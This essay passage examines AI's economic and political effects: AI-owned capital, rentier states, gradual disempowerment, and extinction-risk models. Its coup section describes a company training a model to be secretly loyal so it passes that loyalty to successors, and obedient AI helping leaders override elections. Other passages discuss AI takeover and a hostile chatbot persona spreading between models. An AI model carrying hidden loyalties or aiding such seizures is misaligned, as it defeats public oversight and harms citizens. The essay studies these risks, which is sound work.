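So far, people have owned all the capital. In the dual economy that Growiec and colleagues sketch, AIs own capital too, and the human share of it shrinks towards zero. Growth speeds up, but AIs get an increasing share of it.

Inequality among people might fall in such an economy. Many people would keep working with human-owned machines, perhaps with AI only as a tool, and labour's share of human income could recover. If it returned to 60%, the person with a tenth of the average human's capital would again have 64% of the average human income. But by then humanity might be getting 1% of the world's income.

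The policies above would mostly redistribute that 1%. To keep humanity's share from shrinking, governments would have to tax the AIs as well, though the tax need not be high. Suppose the AIs' capital grows by 20% a year and people's by 10%, because people spend half of what they earn. If people own a tenth of all capital, an annual tax of 1% on the AIs' capital would keep people's share steady, provided they invested the proceeds. The AIs' capital would then grow by 19%. Because the AIs own nine times as much as people do, the tax would add 9 percentage points to the growth of people's capital, bringing it to 19% as well. If governments acted earlier, while people still owned half, the tax would have to be 5%. In either case, governments would have to be able to make the AIs pay.

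## How control of AI can concentrate, and what ownership is then worth

A government that can tax AI still needs a reason to spend the money on its people. Part of the reason today is that people are useful to it. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in their 2025 essay series The Intelligence Curse that states and companies look after ordinary people because they bring in taxes or profits and can affect whether the powerful stay in power.

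Suppose a government spends $10,000 on training that raises a worker's lifetime earnings by $50,000, and it taxes those earnings at 30%. It gets back $15,000, so even a selfish ruler would pay for the training. If AI can do most of the job and the training raises earnings by only $10,000, the government gets back $3,000. It would lose money on the training, but it might still pay because voters want it to.

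People have power over their rulers mostly because they can refuse to cooperate. Workers can strike, taxpayers can hide income, and soldiers can decline to shoot. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, notes that European elites in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries gave up some wealth and power to prevent unrest, which threatened their factories as well as their safety. If AI and robots ran the factories and put down the riots, elites would have much less to fear from unrest.

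People wouldn't lose all of this at once. A strike by accountants might become pointless years before a robot could replace an infantryman. People would also still have the vote, but an election result takes effect only if officials, judges and police act on it. If machines did those jobs, whoever commanded the machines could decide whether to honor the result.

### What happened in oil states

Some governments already get much of their money, often from oil, without needing a productive population. Economists call these rentier states. Countries rich in natural resources tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect a similar "intelligence curse", in which states and companies lose their incentive to invest in people once AI can do their work.

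But oil states have treated their people very differently. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person, and each had an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. Oman expanded its public services quickly, and deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept the oil money.

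Drago and Laine take this comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who think the difference comes from how much rulers fear losing power. Most Gulf monarchies, and Oman in particular, built welfare states in response to credible threats of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this would work with AI, because a ruler can stop paying people off once the danger has passed, and AI surveillance and armed drones might end the danger permanently. Oman is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because AI might remove the fear that led its ruler to provide for his people.

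Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the curse without a threat of revolt. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. Norway had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil, and its civil service was already competent and fairly honest. Drago and Laine also cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already relatively democratic did not.

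This is encouraging for today's democracies, which would also have their institutions in place before the AI money arrived. But oil provides only about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue, so the government still needs workers and taxpayers. Norway's example therefore doesn't show that a democracy can survive once its government no longer needs them.

Oil also runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop the rest of the economy. Saudi Arabia has been encouraging other businesses partly because of this, but a country that lived on AI would not have to plan for its running out. The comparison with oil may be too gloomy in one respect, because if AI made the country rich enough, a tiny tax would keep everyone comfortable, and even a fairly callous government might agree to that. Equatorial Guinea is a reason not to rely on this, since its government did not follow Oman's example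 despite having similar resources.

Some economists use "resource curse" differently, to mean that oil and gas production crowds out manufacturing. Frankel (2026), in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse*, disputes that this necessarily happens and finds that experience in Australia, Chile, Norway and the United States doesn't support the claim. This evidence doesn't count against the comparison with AI, because rulers can neglect people even in a country with plenty of factories.

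### Seizing power with loyal AI

AI could let rulers neglect people, and it could also help a small group seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how such a group could do this using AI systems loyal to it.

People plotting a coup have always needed helpers, who might refuse. Suppose a president needs 20 army commanders to close parliament, and each has an 80% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is 0.8<sup>20</sup>, or about 1%. Real commanders are more likely to obey if they expect the others to, so the president's chances may be much better. But if copies of a single AI model run all 20 units, they will probably all respond the same way. If the model has an 80% chance of obeying, the coup has nearly an 80% chance of getting past this stage.

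The whole process might go like this:

1. The government hands more and more military and police work to AI, because it is cheaper and rival countries are doing the same.
2. Engineers build the systems to obey whoever is at the top of the chain of command. Few people object, since armies want weapons that follow orders.
3. Machines replace so many soldiers and officials that the remaining humans can't stop an order by refusing it.
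4. The leader cancels an election or ignores a court. The machines keep working, and the surveillance system that used to look for criminals finds the people organising protests.

The heads of an AI company might do something similar without holding public office. They could train a model to be secretly loyal to them and sell it to the army. If that model helped train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and outsiders might not find out until the company made use of that loyalty. A company far enough ahead could also put thousands of copies of its best model to work on strategy, hacking and weapons before any rival had a comparable model.

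Solving alignment wouldn't prevent a coup of this kind, since a perfectly obedient AI would help carry it out if ordered to. An AI that refused illegal orders would be much safer. But people who carry out coups often insist that the law is on their side, so the AI might have to decide who was right in a constitutional dispute. It would probably be better for the AI to refuse to take part until the courts had ruled than to fight for its own reading of the constitution. Governments could also restore some of the independence of the 20 commanders by buying AI from several suppliers and letting outsiders inspect how each model was trained.

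The third step is likely to be the slowest, because it requires machines that can patrol streets and guard buildings. Until such machines exist, AI could help a plotter with planning and propaganda, but the plotter would still need soldiers. Drones might shorten that period considerably.

### Concentration within the law

Power could also concentrate without anyone breaking the law. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, describes how this might happen, as a worst case rather than a forecast. Governments want growth and fear falling behind China, so they exempt AI companies from rules about land, energy and data. They also help pay for data centres and protect them from spies. Eventually the companies and the security services become hard to tell apart. Carvalho calls this partnership the "AI complex".

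With state backing, the companies can borrow cheaply and buy up energy suppliers, chip makers and the businesses that use their AI. They can also take the profits of firms they don't own. Suppose an insurer pays its clerks $10 million a year and replaces them with an AI service that costs $2 million. Once the clerks have gone and the insurer has rebuilt its systems around the AI, returning to human staff would cost $12 million a year. If the insurer has no other supplier, the AI company can raise the price to almost $12 million, which is more than the clerks cost. If a whole country depended on AI in this way, a foreign company or government could cut off the service, and the effect would be like a general strike.

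Carvalho finished the paper nine days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a capable model that anyone could download. He accepts that if AI were cheap to develop and run, nobody could threaten to cut off access to it, and each country could have its own. Companies that sell applications might still become dominant. Google, Facebook and Amazon made the most money from the internet, although investors in the 1990s had expected equipment suppliers such as Cisco to do so.

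Cheap AI would reduce the power of AI companies, but it wouldn't make workers necessary again. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory. The family now sells cars, pays wages and taxes, and uses the profits to hire cooks and gardeners. With good enough AI, it could switch the factory to making robots that cook, garden and grow food for the household. It would then need no employees, whereas even a medieval lord needed peasants, a blacksmith and someone to keep the accounts. Most of today's taxes wouldn't apply to the family, because it would sell nothing and pay no wages.

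Even a very rich family seems unlikely to withdraw from the economy completely, because it would find it hard to make its own advanced chips. A government could also tax the family's land and robots instead of its sales. But the family would no longer lose much if other people were ill, uneducated or starving, and it would have little reason to support a government that helped them.

### Losing influence gradually

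*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control without a coup or any AI plotting against people. It gives two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve people. People steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. These systems also need human workers and officials to run, so they fail if they treat people badly enough. The paper argues that this dependence on people matters more than deliberate steering, although it is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

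A company that has humans check every decision will be slower than a competitor that leaves the decisions to AI. Its managers may prefer to keep the humans, but they could lose customers by doing so. AI also affects people's choices before it arrives, because a student who expects it to read X-rays won't spend ten years learning to do so. Carvalho worries that people's abilities could decline in this way, as they put less effort into learning and have fewer skilled people to learn from.

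AI might also change culture by helping destructive ideologies survive. These ideologies have always needed living people to spread them, which limits how much harm they can do before they die out. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this limit disappears if AIs can invent ideas and pass them on to one another. Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Its widely shared conversations ended up in the data that companies used to train later models, and some models from other companies would take on a similar personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and companies now train models not to behave that way. The example shows that such patterns can spread between AIs, but it doesn't show that people would be unable to stop them.

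States would change as their sources of money and force changed. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less need to educate its citizens or listen to them. It might still hold elections, but ministers would rely on AI to explain existing laws and draft new ones, and voters would struggle to tell what they were voting for.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy part of society to correct an unhealthy one only moves the problem. If voters make the state share out the income from AI, for example, people who live on the payments will depend on the state more than ever, just as the state stops depending on them. This is a serious difficulty for a universal basic income, and for a public wealth fund too if the state can stop the dividends. Companies that profit from AI can also spend some of the profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for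 decades.

It is less clear how badly this would end. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay well off but have less and less influence over what the economy produces. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists reach more people than ever while their nations have little power over the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

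The argument for relative disempowerment seems much stronger than the argument for absolute disempowerment, because it needs only competition and convenience. Absolute disempowerment also requires governments to let their people go hungry in an enormously wealthy economy. Equatorial Guinea shows that a government can do something like this, but Kulveit and colleagues have to show that democracies would become like it and that nobody would manage to prevent the change.

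Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in their account each change reinforces the others and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Real societies also push back, and people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Jedlička argues that the expectation of powerful AI could similarly cause strikes, bans or political upheaval before the AI exists, and calls such a break a "social singularity".

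The criticism is a little unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and resist. They answer that companies and governments would have both the motive and the means to weaken resistance. But Jedlička is right that this doesn't show resistance would fail, though it gives reasons why it might.

Resistance could also speed up the process it is meant to stop. Carvalho cites Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that the systems reduce later unrest. Opposition therefore seems most likely to work early, and in countries where protesters can win elections.

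### Whether wealth would protect its owners

Owning capital might give people power even if their work no longer does. Money could buy far more with AI than it does now. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion in 2000, when he started the rocket company Blue Origin. SpaceX started two years later and had much less money for most of its history, but it achieved far more. Bezos could afford to hire plenty of engineers, but he couldn't simply buy a team as good as SpaceX's. If the best engineer is an AI, anyone who can pay for the chips can run a thousand copies of it.

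People with talent but no money would then lose their best chance of overtaking the rich, and whoever was wealthy when AI took over the work might stay wealthy indefinitely. Drago and Laine also expect landlords and energy companies to earn more than ever, while cafés and marketing firms become irrelevant. This is a reason to own capital and to worry about a society in which nobody can rise.

Landowning aristocrats must have felt secure before the Industrial Revolution. They owned most of the capital, dominated politics and had money to invest in canals and factories. Within 100 to 200 years, they had lost most of their influence. Their wealth was in farmland, but the fastest growth was in new industries, where a manufacturer could start with one mill and use its profits to build the next. AI might make today's offices and brands outdated in the same way. Diversifying would help, but an index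 fund can't buy shares in companies that never sell them.

Even if newcomers get only a small part of new wealth, the original owners' share can fall a great deal over time. Suppose that each time the economy doubles, existing owners get 90% of the new wealth, in proportion to what they already have, and newcomers get the other 10%. With each doubling, the original owners' share falls to 95% of what it was, so after 14 doublings they own 49% of everything. This takes 350 years if the economy doubles every 25 years, but only 14 if it doubles every year. In either case, the economy is by then more than 16,000 times larger, and the original owners are about 8,000 times as rich as they were.

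The aristocrats' decline is therefore better evidence that the rich can lose power than that they will lose their comfort, since many of the aristocrats' descendants are still rich. If the newcomers are AIs that can own property, humanity as a whole loses its share, but if the law allows only humans to own things, the new fortunes belong to other people. Even then, the owners might not have much control. Shareholders already know far less about a company than its managers do, and they would find it even harder to oversee AI managers that worked faster than a person could read.

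Fernando Borretti's June 2026 essay, *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, argues that even a fortune in AI shares would not be safe. Shareholders depend on the state to enforce their claims, and AI would leave them with nothing to offer the state in return, because machines would run the companies, design the weapons and fight. In a major war, a government could seize a company's factories, and the shareholders could do little except sue.

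Assadi expects such seizures to backfire because everyone else would stop working and investing. Borretti argues that obedient AIs would keep working for the new owner, as bees keep making honey after the beekeeper takes some. The AIs would also own nothing, so they wouldn't fear losing property.

Borretti expects politicians to lose power next. Humans need sleep and take hours to make decisions, so a state that let AI command its forces would beat one that waited for its president to decide. Each government would hand more decisions to AI to keep up with its enemies, until its human leaders had only ceremonial roles. That is quite plausible if the states are at war or close to it. In peacetime, they could agree to keep humans in command of their weapons, though each would need a way to check that the others had done so.

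But Borretti makes the state and the rich sound more separate than they are. Ministers own shares, donors pay for election campaigns, and millions of voters have pensions invested in the same companies. A government might become more popular by confiscating the shares of 100 billionaires, but it would probably lose the next election if it confiscated everybody's pension. Widespread ownership could therefore protect large shareholders as well as small ones, as long as elections still decided who governed.

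Séb Krier replies to fears of rule by the rich that law and democracy don't simply follow capital. British history partly supports him. In 1918, when the richest 1% of people in Britain owned more than half of its wealth, Parliament gave the vote to all men over 21, including those who owned nothing. But Britain's rulers had badly needed many of those men to fight in the First World War or make shells for it. Krier's point is a good reason to think voters could still limit the power of capital now, but it is less reassuring about a time when the state no longer needs them.

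A small investor could also lose their shares without any change in the law. Most shares exist only as entries in a database. If AI made it easy to forge records, recordings and correspondence, a small investor might struggle to prove that an entry was theirs, and a court might be unable to tell whether it was. A large shareholder could afford people and machines to defend a claim.

### Who has the computing power now

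Chip ownership is the easiest part of AI concentration to measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If their share kept rising at the same pace, it would be about 76% by the end of 2026. According to Epoch AI, Google had the most, largely because it designs its own chips.

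The companies that own the chips often rent them to others. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 10% to 15% of the world's total. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta were probably using less than half. But Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic to keep increasing their share during 2026 because their revenue and funding were growing quickly.

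No single company was therefore close to controlling most of the world's AI. A developer that rents its chips also needs the owner's cooperation, which gives some protection against a coup by either. But a government could give orders to both if the data centres were on its territory, so one president may still be able to take control of computing power spread among several companies.

Voting rights can be more concentrated than ownership. Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta both have a class of shares with ten votes each. A founder who holds 10% of a company's shares, all with ten votes, has about 53% of the votes if every other share has one. Alphabet has also issued shares with no votes at all. Someone who saves through an index fund can therefore get a proportional part of the profits but have almost no influence on what the company does with its AI.

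None of these figures shows whom the AI would obey in a crisis. A company might own a quarter of the world's chips and still have no power to arrest people, while a government whose army relied on AI might need far fewer chips to enforce its orders. It would be more useful to know how many soldiers and officials a government could do without, or how many of a company's major decisions AI makes, one of the measures Kulveit and colleagues propose.

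Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country (the OECD is a group of mostly rich democracies). Most of the revenue came from taxes on people's wages and spending, so these governments still had a strong financial reason to want people in work. Saudi Arabia, by contrast, gets about 75% of its revenue from oil.

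## Whether economics is worth studying if control decides the outcome

If an AI takes over and leaves people with nothing, no tax, dividend or retraining scheme that economists designed beforehand will help them. Someone who expects this could reasonably say that studying wages and ownership is a waste, and that economists should try to prevent a takeover instead.

Growiec and colleagues accept part of this objection, writing that their redistribution policies would become "irrelevant" if an AI seized all capital and ignored human property. They compare those policies on the assumption that people avoid this outcome, so their advice is useful only if people do. People likewise save for a pension because they may well live to 80, even though it would be useless if they died at 50. It is harder to tell whether the same effort would do more good elsewhere.

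### Comparing two projects

As a made-up example, suppose a foundation can fund one of two projects. A safety project would cut the chance of takeover by 0.1 percentage points. An economics project would make the outcome 1% better if people keep control and have no effect if they lose it. Assume a future in which people keep control is worth 1 and a takeover is worth 0.

The safety project is then worth 0.001. The economics project is worth 0.01 times the chance that people keep control.

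| Chance that people keep control | Safety project | Economics project |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| 10% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 5% | 0.001 | 0.0005 |

At 70%, the economics project is worth seven times as much. At 5%, the safety project is worth twice as much.

The ranking also depends on how much each project can change. A high risk is a reason to work on safety only if the work can reduce it. If the safety project cut the risk by one percentage point, it would be worth 0.01 and would rank higher at any of these probabilities. But someone who thinks takeover is 95% likely may think so because they believe little can be done to prevent it, in which case the safety project might cut the risk by only 0.01 percentage points.

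A better objection is that distribution can wait. People can fix an unfair tax system later if they keep control, but they can't undo a takeover. Suppose they would make 80% of the economics project's improvement later anyway. At a 70% chance of keeping control, the project is then worth only 0.0014, barely more than the safety project. Some of the work can wait, such as setting the exact rate of a consumption tax in 2060. Deciding who owns AI companies, or whether the public gets a stake, is more urgent because the owners may later be powerful enough to block any change.

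### How economics affects control

The example also assumes that economics has no effect on the chance of takeover. Growiec and Prettner (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *The Economics of p(doom)*. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similar catastrophe.) Like Kulveit and colleagues, they expect competition to push companies into handing decisions over to AI. Preventing this kind of takeover would mean changing companies' incentives, perhaps through liability, taxes or international agreements, all of which economists study.

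Growiec and Prettner also argue that people can't have both control and the fastest growth. Once machines do everything else, human decisions become the bottleneck, so growth can explode only after AI takes over the decisions too. This seems too strong, since a company's shareholders can vote once a year without slowing its factories. But if human oversight slows growth even a little, people will have to decide how much growth to give up for it.

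They don't think a well-meaning AI would eliminate questions of distribution either, because it would still have to weigh one person's welfare against another's. If it maximised total welfare, it might create an enormous population with lives barely worth living. If it maximised the average, it might keep the population small by limiting births or even killing people. If it considered only the worst-off person, it would redistribute until everyone had the same. Someone would have to decide how the AI should weigh people's welfare before giving it control, because people might not be able to correct it afterwards.

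### How much extinction risk growth is worth

The economist Charles Jones studies the choice between growth and survival most directly in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024). He imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% for each year it runs but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and asks how long people should run it.

Society should develop AI as long as the extra growth is worth more than the lives it puts at risk. In Jones's model, that holds until a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption (10% growth ÷ 1% risk). In the United States, a year of life is now worth roughly $250,000, about six times a year's consumption of $40,000, so society should start. But that ratio rises as people get richer, and at some point society should stop.

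How long people should run the AI depends on their risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a risk aversion of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. People should then run the AI for 40 years and become 55 times as rich, despite a one-in-three chance of extinction. At a risk aversion of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, having become 57% richer and taken a 4% risk of extinction. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never start the AI at either level of risk aversion.

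Jones also considers an AI that poses a single risk at the start. The table gives the highest risk worth taking for three possible rewards.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth a year | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Unlimited consumption adds little in the lower rows because wellbeing has an upper limit there. Under Jones's numbers, when risk aversion is 2, an average American's wellbeing is 6, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. If the economy would otherwise stand still, that gain would justify at most a one-in-seven risk. Ordinary growth would provide about half of the gain anyway, which lowers the maximum acceptable risk to 7.1%.

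Longer lives don't run into this ceiling, so they justify far more risk. But doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years is a very large reward, and AI might provide some of it without anyone building a dangerous superintelligence. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people would consider the risk of extinction much worse, so they should accept less risk than the table suggests.

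Jones notes that poor people have more reason than rich people to accept the gamble. By his formula, if risk aversion is 2, a year of life is worth only 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half the American average. She should accept even the AI with a 2% yearly risk, which the average American should refuse. But this assumes that her consumption grows by 10% a year. If all the gains go to people who own capital, she bears the same risk of death and gains nothing. So whether a risk of extinction is worth taking depends on how the income is divided.

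*The Economics of p(doom)* gives a much stricter answer. Growiec and Prettner assume a risk aversion of 1.5, growth of 30% a year after an AI takeover, and a 3% discount rate, so wellbeing counts for 3% less with each year of delay. They calculate that a planner acting for everyone should accept an immediate extinction risk of no more than 0.28%. If extinction were certain to come later, the planner should accept it only if it were at least 196 years away.

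Growiec and Prettner's tolerable risk of 0.28% depends heavily on how they value life. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum they need to survive, so someone who spends $47,000 a year would need only one dollar a year to survive. This makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, whereas Jones values it at six. With Jones's value and everything else unchanged, the tolerable risk rises to about 16%. Growiec and Prettner are right that even a small chance of extinction matters a great deal, but their model doesn't establish that 1% would be too much.

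All these calculations are about extinction, which is only one possible result of a takeover. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* objects that such work assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without examining what it would gain by doing so. If some takeovers would leave most people alive, the chance of extinction is lower than the chance of losing control. People might still want to avoid a takeover they would survive, and Jones's model doesn't measure how much they would value avoiding it.

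### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's GDP in response to a disease that threatened to kill roughly 0.3% of people. American agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety rules, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per person. Jones suggests that spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified if the risk comes within two decades, depending on how much the spending reduces it.

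Jones's main example has a 1% risk of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He calculates that people should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, without counting any benefit to future generations. Across many combinations of assumptions, the recommended spending averages more than 8% of GDP.

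The 15.8% figure looks far too high. Over ten years, it would cost about $134,000 per person and cut the risk from 1% to about 0.67%. If a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth only about $33,000 per person. The formula seems to compare ten years of protection with one year of spending.

His more modest suggestion of at least 1% of GDP is easier to defend. It would cost about $8,500 a person over ten years, so it would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of death by more than 0.085 percentage points. That seems a small reduction for an effort on that scale, although nobody knows how much the money would reduce the risk. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent only about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020. The total has surely grown since then, but 1% of American GDP alone would be nearly $300 billion a year.

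Growiec and Prettner also calculate that people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This assumes a risk aversion of 1, where the high value of life makes much less difference. The sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds, because the economy in this example grows by 30% a year. People would start on an eighth of today's consumption but return to today's level in about seven years.

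### Whether going faster is safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that slowing technological progress can increase the risk. If a society already has dangerous technology, such as nuclear weapons, something could go wrong in each year it spends at that stage, and faster progress gets it through the stage sooner. Richer people are also willing to give up more consumption for safety, so growth can make the risk low sooner.

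Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish this "state risk" from "transition risk", the danger of developing the next technology. If ten experiments each have a 1% chance of disaster, doing them in five years instead of ten brings the danger forward but doesn't change the total. However, hurrying may also make each experiment more dangerous. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes a passage in which Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster growth then increases transition risk. The safest speed may be limited, but it is above zero as long as there is any state risk.

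A made-up formula shows how this works. Let s be the speed of progress compared with today's, and suppose the total risk is

9% ÷ s + 1% × s.

The first term is state risk, which falls as people spend less time in danger, and the second is transition risk, which rises as they take less care. The total is 10% at today's speed, 6% at three times that speed, and 10% again at nine times. If state risk were 1% and transition risk 9%, the safest speed would be a third of today's.

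Trammell and Aschenbrenner write in the abstract of their revised paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), that the safest growth rate "may easily be high". This is a good argument against stopping all technology, but a weaker one for racing to build superintelligence, because much of that danger comes from the transition itself and competitors have reasons to skimp on safety.

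Growiec and Prettner cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who in 2020 put the chance of an existential catastrophe within about a century at one in six, with 10 percentage points of that from AI. The other 7 points or so average about 0.07 points a year. By this rough calculation, even if a safe superintelligence would end every other danger at once, delaying it by a year would make people safer overall if they used the year to cut the risk from AI by more than 0.07 points.

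### What interest rates can reveal

Investors have money at stake in the future, so their behaviour might show what they expect. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that both a boom and extinction should raise interest rates well before they happen. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon or to die soon, so lenders would demand a higher return.

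The standard formula for the interest rate after inflation is roughly

impatience + risk aversion × expected growth in consumption + yearly chance of death.

With impatience of 1%, risk aversion of 1.5 and growth of 2%, the interest rate is 4%. If everyone expected 30% growth, it would be 46%. Even a 10% chance that such growth would start within a year would raise the one-year rate to about 8%. A 1% yearly chance of extinction would add about one percentage point.

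Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that long-term interest rates in early 2023 were too low for investors to be expecting either outcome within about 30 years. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* cites their work as more cautious than a survey of AI researchers, whose median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047. The conclusion about interest rates is nearly four years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since, so it is better evidence of what investors believed in 2023 than of what will happen.

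Interest rates might also stay low even if investors expected transformative AI. The formula depends on growth in savers' own consumption, and workers who expect AI to take their jobs have a reason to save more, which pushes rates down even if the economy as a whole is about to boom. Someone who correctly bets on extinction won't be alive to collect, though they could borrow and spend the money first. Rates can also rise for other reasons, such as heavy borrowing to build data centres. A jump in rates would be worth noticing, but it wouldn't show whether investors expected rapid growth or extinction.

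### How far risk estimates differ

Estimates of the danger range from almost nothing to near certainty. Growiec and Prettner take many of their estimates from a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. Among the scientists who developed modern machine learning, Yann LeCun puts the danger below 0.01%, Yoshua Bengio at about 20% and Geoffrey Hinton at about 50%. Yudkowsky puts it above 95%. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given figures of about 10% to 25% while continuing to build more powerful systems.

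Groups tend to give lower estimates than the best-known individuals. In March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, with about 3 percentage points of that from AI. They may be too optimistic, because forecasters who underestimate the risk of extinction won't lose points if it happens. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Superforecasters gave 0.38%, but that was in a 2022 tournament, before most of the recent progress in AI. These figures come from different years and don't all describe the same event, so averaging them would mean very little.

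They also don't answer the question in the comparison of the two projects, which is how likely people are to keep control. Growiec and Prettner divide the future into four steps: transformative AI arrives, it takes over, its goals are bad from the start, or its goals are good at first but later go wrong and nobody can correct them. If each step has a 50% chance, the chance of doom is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 19%.

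They then choose probabilities for each step that roughly reproduce the published estimates. These choices are theirs, not the forecasters', and they give the following results:

| Whose estimate they match | Doom | People keep control | A well-meaning AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 48% | 37% | 15% |
| Yoshua Bengio | 19% | 75% | 6% |
| Elon Musk | 15% | 20% | 65% |
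| Superforecasters | 0.4% | 98% | 2% |

The Bengio and Musk rows have similar chances of doom, but people are nearly four times as likely to keep control in the Bengio row. Someone who agreed with the Musk row should be fairly relaxed about survival but doubt that today's tax proposals will matter, since a well-meaning AI would probably decide who gets what.

In the earlier example, the economics project is worth more whenever people have more than a 10% chance of keeping control, and only the Yudkowsky row falls below that. The result would change if the safety project were ten times as effective, so knowing what each project can achieve may be more useful than a better estimate of doom. Even so, the risk of takeover alone makes economics a waste of time only if someone is extremely pessimistic.

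### What this means for saving now

People deciding how much to save face the same uncertainty. Some well-paid people in Silicon Valley worry that they have only a few years to get rich before AI makes everyone's position permanent. Scott Alexander mocks this fear of a "permanent underclass" in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He thinks few futures end with a handful of people owning everything, and that even then the rest could live very well on charity. At worst, he jokes, they would each own a moon in a galaxy belonging to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth.

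Alexander sets out the argument more seriously in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*. If AI doesn't transform the economy, people will still be able to work. If it makes the economy 100 times as large, $25,000 in the stock market could become $2.5 million. Redistributing about 1% of wealth would then be enough to support people without savings, and charity and government already redistribute about 27% of American income. He therefore sees little benefit, apart from pride, in turning a six-figure fortune into an eight-figure one.

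He does recommend having enough savings to get through the transition, which could be very hard for the people who lose their jobs first. This is probably the most useful part of his advice. At 30% growth a year, the economy takes nearly 18 years to grow 100-fold, and at 10% it takes 48. Someone who loses their job and spends $40,000 a year will use up $25,000 in less than eight months, long before it could grow to $2.5 million. They would need one sum to live on and another to leave invested.

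The argument also depends on share prices keeping up with the economy and on somebody still honouring the shares. *on owning galaxies* calls it a failure of imagination to think that property rights will survive the arrival of superintelligence. Fernando Borretti also argued that AI shares wouldn't protect their owners. They may be right about some futures, but that is a reason to expect less from savings rather than to stop saving. A 20% chance that a pension will be worthless when its owner retires in 30 years costs the saver, on average, as much as an extra fund charge of 0.74% a year. Even a 50% chance is like a charge of 2.3% a year, which is expensive but wouldn't make most people give up on a pension.

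The chance of a boom is a better reason to save a little less, since people who become much richer will need their savings less. But no one can be sure that the boom will come or that they will get a share of it, and Musk's advice not to save for retirement works only if both happen. Someone who saves and then lives through a boom will have missed some holidays and restaurant meals, while someone who stops saving at 35 and reaches 67 in an ordinary economy may have to live on very little for 20 years.
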